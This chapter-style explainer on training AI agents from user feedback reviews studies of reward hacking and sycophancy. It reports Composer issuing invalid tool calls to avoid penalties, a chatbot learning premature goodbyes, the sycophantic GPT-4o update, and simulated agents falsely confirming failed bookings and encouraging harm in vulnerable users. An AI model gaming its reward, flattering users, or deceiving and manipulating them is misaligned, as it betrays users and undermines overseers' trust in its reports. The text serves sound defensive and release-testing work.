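For some work, no trustworthy second judge exists. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers could see the peak only because they had the correct answers. They point out that on open-ended work, a developer cannot locate the peak and may train well past it.

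Kenton and colleagues' remedy makes the exact stopping point matter less. They also train the policy to act as a critic, which argues against each solution before the judge decides. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers, and stayed near its peak for many more steps. The critic had to be limited to 150 words, because without a limit it learned to exploit the judge, winning almost every exchange by writing at length. They tested only problems with a definite answer, so it is unclear how well a critic would work for questions such as whether a page looks trustworthy.

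For the barber's agent, the developer could run short trials with several KL penalties, save each policy at regular intervals, and plot a second judge's score against the KL divergence. The second judge should use evidence that the reward model lacks, such as test bookings and database queries. Choosing the best of many saved policies also optimises slightly against the second judge, so people should compare the chosen policy with an earlier one on new requests. An average score can also hide rare faults, so the developer has to search separately for lost appointments and other serious harm, and reject any policy that causes them, wherever it lies on the curve.

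## Learning from people who use the agent

Once a policy passes these checks, the developer can release it and learn from people's reactions. A few users press a thumbs-up button, but most of the evidence is implicit feedback, which comes from what people do or say next. The barber might keep the agent's calendar code, repeat a request, or tell the agent that customers shouldn't need an account.

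Learning from live use removes the mismatch between simulated training and real use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. A language model playing the barber might accept user accounts because many websites have them, while the real barber knows customers who would give up if they had to create one.

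Real reactions are harder to learn from than ratings, though. Most replies get no reaction, and the reactions people do give often reflect the agent's tone or their own mood. The barber may thank the agent weeks before anyone notices a mistake. Training on approval also favours pleasing people over helping them. And the agent's mistakes now affect a real appointment list.

### A new checkpoint every five hours

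Jackson and colleagues work at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, and they train its agent, Composer, on live use. Each cycle has five steps:

1. People work with the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
2. The system converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint takes a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to catch any significant decline.
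5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version in training. Even so, the reward is noisy, and each update needs a large batch.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Replies also arrived 10.3% sooner, which may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues report no sample sizes or margins of error.

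These measures mostly capture faults that users notice quickly. Composer currently receives feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit. If the barber's page loses appointments and nobody notices for a week, a developer working at Cursor's pace could release 33 more checkpoints, all trained on data in which the faulty code counts as a success.

### Two ways around the reward

Composer exploited two flaws in Cursor's reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

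Some illustrative numbers show why this paid. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt then earns, on average,

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

A successful attempt earns +1 and a failed one earns −1, but a broken call earns 0 because the system discards the example. A broken call therefore has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. The discarded example doesn't affect training directly, but each penalised attempt makes honest attempts less likely and the alternatives more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. A broken call then earns −1, which is worse than the expected reward of an honest attempt with any chance of success.

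The second flaw was that Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of the reward depended on the code it wrote. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, and the share of replies with edits fell steeply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

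Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to hide, because people trying to finish a job are less likely to tolerate failures that would pass a benchmark. Each exploit then works like a bug report. This argument is convincing for exploits that users can see, such as an agent never editing anything, but much less so when users cannot check the result.

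### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot using the heart emojis that users can attach to its replies. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, 10% of them with hearts, to predict which would get one. They combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

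| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, and helpfulness fell considerably. People often use a heart to end a conversation, so in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. The reward model also gave justified refusals lower scores, and its scores did not reliably separate accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

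The same reward model was much more useful for prediction. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users gave. Han and colleagues recommend using it, alongside other checks, to decide whether to release a new version.

Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Composer's reward had the opposite effect because asking a question avoided a penalty. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chat models in production, suggests a reason for the drop. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer and not to an early clarifying reply, so a reward model trained on thumbs scores long answers above questions. Such training could stop the barber's agent from asking about accounts, even though that question made the barber happier with the result.

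*CharacterFlywheel* also reports that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and that reward models pick up the mood of earlier turns instead of the quality of the last reply. After a failed experiment, its developers stopped using these signals as direct rewards and now use them only as extra scores for ranking finished replies, which limits how far the model can exploit them.

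### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of their interests. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI describes the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

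The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

An extra reward can lead a model to favor flattery over honesty even if the primary reward stays the same. For example, the primary reward might score an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the reward based on users' thumbs ratings scores them 0.4 and 0.9.

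| Weight on thumbs | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.25 |

The honest reply still ranks higher at the lower weight, but the flattering reply ranks higher when the weight is above 0.4. The thumbs signal may be useful on most prompts and still reverse the ranking on prompts like this one.

The new model did well in OpenAI's offline tests, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the model in a small A/B test. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they measured much the same approval that training had rewarded and were not an independent check. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

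The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release process so that testers' impressions of problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also committed to adding sycophancy tests, giving more weight to hands-on testing, trying some updates on volunteers first, and announcing even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

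### Manipulation of a vulnerable few

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in simulation that training on user approval can cause worse problems than flattery (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by language models.

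In one setting, a user asks for help with a booking, such as a flight. The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this, and reporting the error tends to earn a thumbs-down. After training, the agent told users that the booking had succeeded, carried on as if it had never tried to book, or discouraged them from making the trip. The false confirmation closely resembles the fake "Booking confirmed" page from earlier sections, except that it misled a user who could not see the error rather than an automated judge.

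In another setting, users described problems such as substance abuse to a chatbot acting as a therapist. The researchers made a small share of these users gullible or dependent, so that they rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This policy earns more reward than treating everyone the same way, because the model gains reward from the 2% without losing any from the other 98%.

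Harm concentrated in so few users is difficult to find. When 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of them, and average scores hardly change. At that rate, standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original. The model's written reasoning was also of little help in detecting the harm, because it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

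Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first mixed safety examples into the training data. Even at 75% of the data, these examples reduced the harm only a little, but they improved benchmark scores, which could falsely reassure a developer. The second used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations, but the agent then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

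Later results with real users are milder. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too early, and GPT-4o learned to agree and flatter. Both cases confirm that models exploit user approval outside simulations, but neither shows a model singling out vulnerable people, and the developers do not report looking for this. The evidence for such targeting still comes from simulated users and small models.

### Thanks for work that failed

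The booking experiment depends on a user who rewards a failure without knowing it. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied how such mistakes accumulate over weeks. Small models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters worked on 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Kongsilp completed 127 runs, which lasted from six days to a year.

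The first tasks came from WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the smaller model began with a score of about 13 out of 100. The table shows its average score after 14 days under different judges.

| Who chose the lessons | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's explicit verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

The model that judged its own work had reached 55 by day 7, so a one-week trial would have looked like a success.

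Kongsilp then trained a separate model to judge attempts from users' reactions. When users behaved more realistically, some thanked the agent warmly for trying but left without buying anything, and the model counted this as praise. In three of five runs, training on one to three of these misjudged attempts on the first night was enough to make the agent stop completing purchases, and it never recovered.

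An improved reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if not. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8%. With this reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but those four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for the runs judged by the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few attempts to learn from caused the decline.

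The last experiment used customer-service tasks in which the customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. The reader interpreted the customers correctly, but customers often sincerely thanked the agent for work it had not done, so 80% of the accepted lessons were failures. Training on these lessons lowered the larger model's success rate from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, possibly because about three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks.

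These models are very small, and on WebShop they mostly learned to press the "buy" button, so a strong coding agent would probably not collapse after one night of training on bad feedback. But the limit on what users can know applies to any model. The barber can see whether the page asks for an account but not whether two customers can book the same hour, so the barber's thanks for preventing double bookings are no evidence that the feature works.

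### Turning complaints into corrections

A thumbs-down only shows that something was wrong, while a written complaint often explains what to change. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a million recorded ChatGPT conversations and found that users retried a request with some feedback in 26.5% of their messages and expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%.

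In reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), a model rewrites its earlier reply in response to the user's complaint. The rewrite and the original become a preference pair for DPO. Each pair comes with a summary of the user's earlier conversations, so that the model can connect the correction with that person's tastes. In a second version, a reward model uses this summary to rank 64 candidate replies.

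An automated judge compared the 8-billion-parameter model's replies with the original ChatGPT replies, and the model's win rate rose from 32.5% before training to 52.0% after. However, rewriting replies without seeing the complaint raised it to 46.3%, so the users' feedback accounts for only about six of the 20 points. Filtering mattered more than the feedback, since the gain was only 2.5 points without a reward model to discard poor rewrites. Ten people judged 50 replies each and preferred the trained model to the starting one 72.6% of the time.

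The conversations were real, but Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from their own model to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. Some of the users' complaints may therefore be about faults that the new replies don't have. The data was also fixed, so users never reacted to the model as it changed.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses corrections to train the model behind OpenClaw, a personal agent. A judge model scores each reply +1, 0 or −1 based on the user's next message. If that message contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also writes a short hint. The hint is added to the original request, and the agent's model recomputes the probability of each word in its earlier reply. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards the recomputed ones, so one correction provides guidance for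 every word of the reply.

Qwen3-32B, a larger language model, played three users, each with a preference that the agent had to discover. When all three users shared one agent model, the method satisfied them after an average of 10.3 sessions, compared with 14.1 for scores alone, 29.7 for hints alone and 14.5 for a tool that stores notes about users. When each user had a separate agent model, the method needed 15.0 sessions and the note-taking tool 15.1. Written notes might therefore work as well for a single barber, and they would be easier to inspect and correct. The preferences were also simple, such as avoiding bold text or writing at least 100 tokens, and Wang and colleagues did not test anything like a barber's idea of a trustworthy page.

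### Learning from purchases

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, combine corrections with a reaction that involves no politeness. They used logs from a shopping agent on the Chinese retail site JD.com. For about 6,300 sessions that ended in a purchase, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rank the purchased product highly. If that product appears in place k among the first ten, the reward is

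r = 1 / log₂(k + 1)

First place earns 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. A product outside the first ten earns nothing.

In a second stage, the model learned from customers' follow-up messages using a method similar to the hints in OpenClaw-RL. About two thirds of the usable messages added a requirement that the agent could have inferred from the customer's profile, the conversation or common sense. Removing these messages from training did the most harm to the model's ability to resolve complaints.

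After training on purchases, the purchased product came first in 41.1% of test sessions, up from 26.8%, and the second stage raised this to 42.1%. The share of replies that resolved the customer's complaint rose from about 55% to 57% after the first stage and 60% after the second. These complaint figures may be too high, because DeepSeek-V3.2 both interpreted the complaints for training and judged whether the new replies resolved them.

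Zhang and colleagues tested the model on past sessions without a live trial. In such a test, choosing a product that the customer would have liked better but never bought counts as a mistake. The reward also ignores returns, so a purchase the customer later regrets counts as a success. Completed bookings would be a similar signal for a booking page, and similarly limited, because they don't show why other customers left.

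### Credit from the user's next message

A purchase comes at the end of a session, so it doesn't show which earlier step helped. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* uses each user message to score everything the agent did since the previous one. The score is +1 if the user confirms a result or supplies information the agent asked for, 0 if the reply is vague, and −1 if the user challenges a solution, asks for clarification or changes the goal.

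The method compares this reaction with those in other attempts at the same task that reached the same turn. It then adds half of the resulting credit to the credit for the final outcome:

credit = outcome credit + 0.5 × reaction credit

Suppose four attempts at the barber's page all fail. Their outcomes are the same, so each gets an outcome credit of 0. If the barber's second message confirms the work in two attempts and objects in the other two, the reaction credit is +1 for the first two and −1 for the others. The stretch of work before that message then gets a credit of +0.5 or −0.5, respectively. In the experiments, 31% to 39% of groups had identical outcomes and so no outcome credit.

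The average success rate on nine sets of customer-service tasks rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The gains were largest on telephone-support tasks, where customers carry out instructions on their own phones and report what happened. When the researchers randomised the reactions or shifted them by one turn, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than with outcomes alone, which is good evidence that the content and timing of reactions matter.

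However, a language model played the customers and privately labelled each of its own reactions. Real users provide no such labels, so a developer would have to infer them from the text, with errors like those in Kongsilp's experiments. The labels can also penalize good work. If the barber decides halfway through to close on Mondays, the agent's earlier work loses credit even if nothing was wrong with it.

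The next table lists the training experiments by the kind of user involved.

| Work | Users | Signal | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | Real, live | Responses to code edits | 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups |
| Han and colleagues | Real, live | Hearts | Up to 28% more hearts, less helpful replies |
| Jin and colleagues | Real, recorded | Written complaints | Win rate up from 32.5% to 52.0% |
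| Zhang and colleagues | Real, recorded | Purchases and corrections | Purchased product first in 42.1% of sessions, up from 26.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated | Scores and hints from the next message | Preferences learned in about 10 sessions |
| *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* | Simulated | The next message, with the final outcome | Success up by 5.9 and 10.2 points |
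| Kongsilp | Simulated | Reactions to finished tasks | Early gains, then decline or collapse |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated | Thumbs up or down | Deception and targeted manipulation |

Only the first two rows show how real users responded to a model after it had trained on their feedback, and both results come from the companies that sell or run the product.

### Consent and whose preferences count

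An agent's record of the barber's job contains customers' names, phone numbers and appointments, whereas a rating of a chat reply reveals little about the person who gives it. The barber can agree to share their own messages, but not their customers' details. Zhang and colleagues anonymised their shopping logs, which is a sensible minimum, though a free-text message can still identify someone.

A developer should ask for one permission to provide the service and another to train on the data, and the agent should work equally well for people who refuse the second. Removing customer records before the data leaves the barber's system is safer than cleaning them up later, because deleting a log does not undo what a model has already learned from it. Kongsilp's small models could train entirely on the user's device, which would keep the records private but make it harder for the developer to notice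 when a model goes wrong.

The people who react are also a poor sample of the people who use the agent. In Meta's data, hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and training on them made the chatbot more cheerful. When Jin and colleagues had a language model infer the tastes of 5,000 ChatGPT users, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious, professional tone and 4.9% a casual one. The two studies covered different products, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that training on hearts could give every user the style preferred by those who react.

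A developer can reduce this bias by limiting how much data each person contributes. Without a limit, an agency that builds 200 websites a month would count 200 times as much as a barber who builds one. In a further test by Jin and colleagues, data from 1,268 users produced a better model than the same amount of data from ten users. The data also leaves out people who never speak to the agent, such as the barber's customers, who will use the page every week. The developer has to seek out their views separately.

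### A release procedure

The developer of the barber's agent first has to decide how far to trust each reaction.

| Reaction | Good evidence that | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| The barber says customers shouldn't need an account | This page should not require one | Another shop may need accounts |
| The barber keeps the code for a month | Nothing obvious went wrong | The barber may never have looked at it |
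| The barber thanks the agent | The exchange was pleasant | The bookings may not be reaching the shop |
| Customers complete bookings | The page works for them | Other customers may have given up |
| The barber doesn't reply | Almost nothing | Silence can follow success or failure |

Specific corrections and completed bookings deserve the most weight. Thanks should count only when the barber could check the result, or when a test confirms it. The release itself could then follow six steps:

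1. Keep every failed or invalid action in the training data, since discarding them led to Composer's first exploit.
2. Track behaviour as well as reward. Sudden changes in how often the agent edits, asks questions, refuses or says goodbye can reveal an exploit while approval is still rising.
3. Run the tests that user approval cannot replace. Make the booking tool fail and check that the agent reports it, try to book one hour from two browsers, and see whether the agent gives in when a user insists on something false. Repeat some conversations with users who seem dependent or easily persuaded, and compare the advice.
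4. Let experienced testers use the agent freely, and allow them to block the release without a number to support their objection.
5. Release the new version to a small share of users who have agreed to try it, working on copies of their data where possible.
6. Wait long enough for delayed faults to appear before training on the results or expanding the release. A five-hour cycle is reasonable for the wording of a reply but far too short for changes to how the agent handles appointments.

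A larger A/B test is a poor substitute for the third step. Suppose an update doubles the rate of a serious fault from one to two in 100,000 replies. With a million replies per version, as in Meta's test, the developer would expect about 10 cases with the old version and 20 with the new one. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time.

The developer should also set the conditions for a rollback before the release, so that an encouraging A/B result doesn't influence the choice. They should restore the previous version after one confirmed case of lost appointments, a false report of success, or advice that exploits a vulnerable user. An unexplained shift in behaviour should at least pause the rollout. If the developer retrains the agent in a rapid loop, they also have to stop collecting training data from the faulty version, or later versions will learn from the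 same mistakes. The agent needs a recent backup of the barber's appointments before it changes anything.
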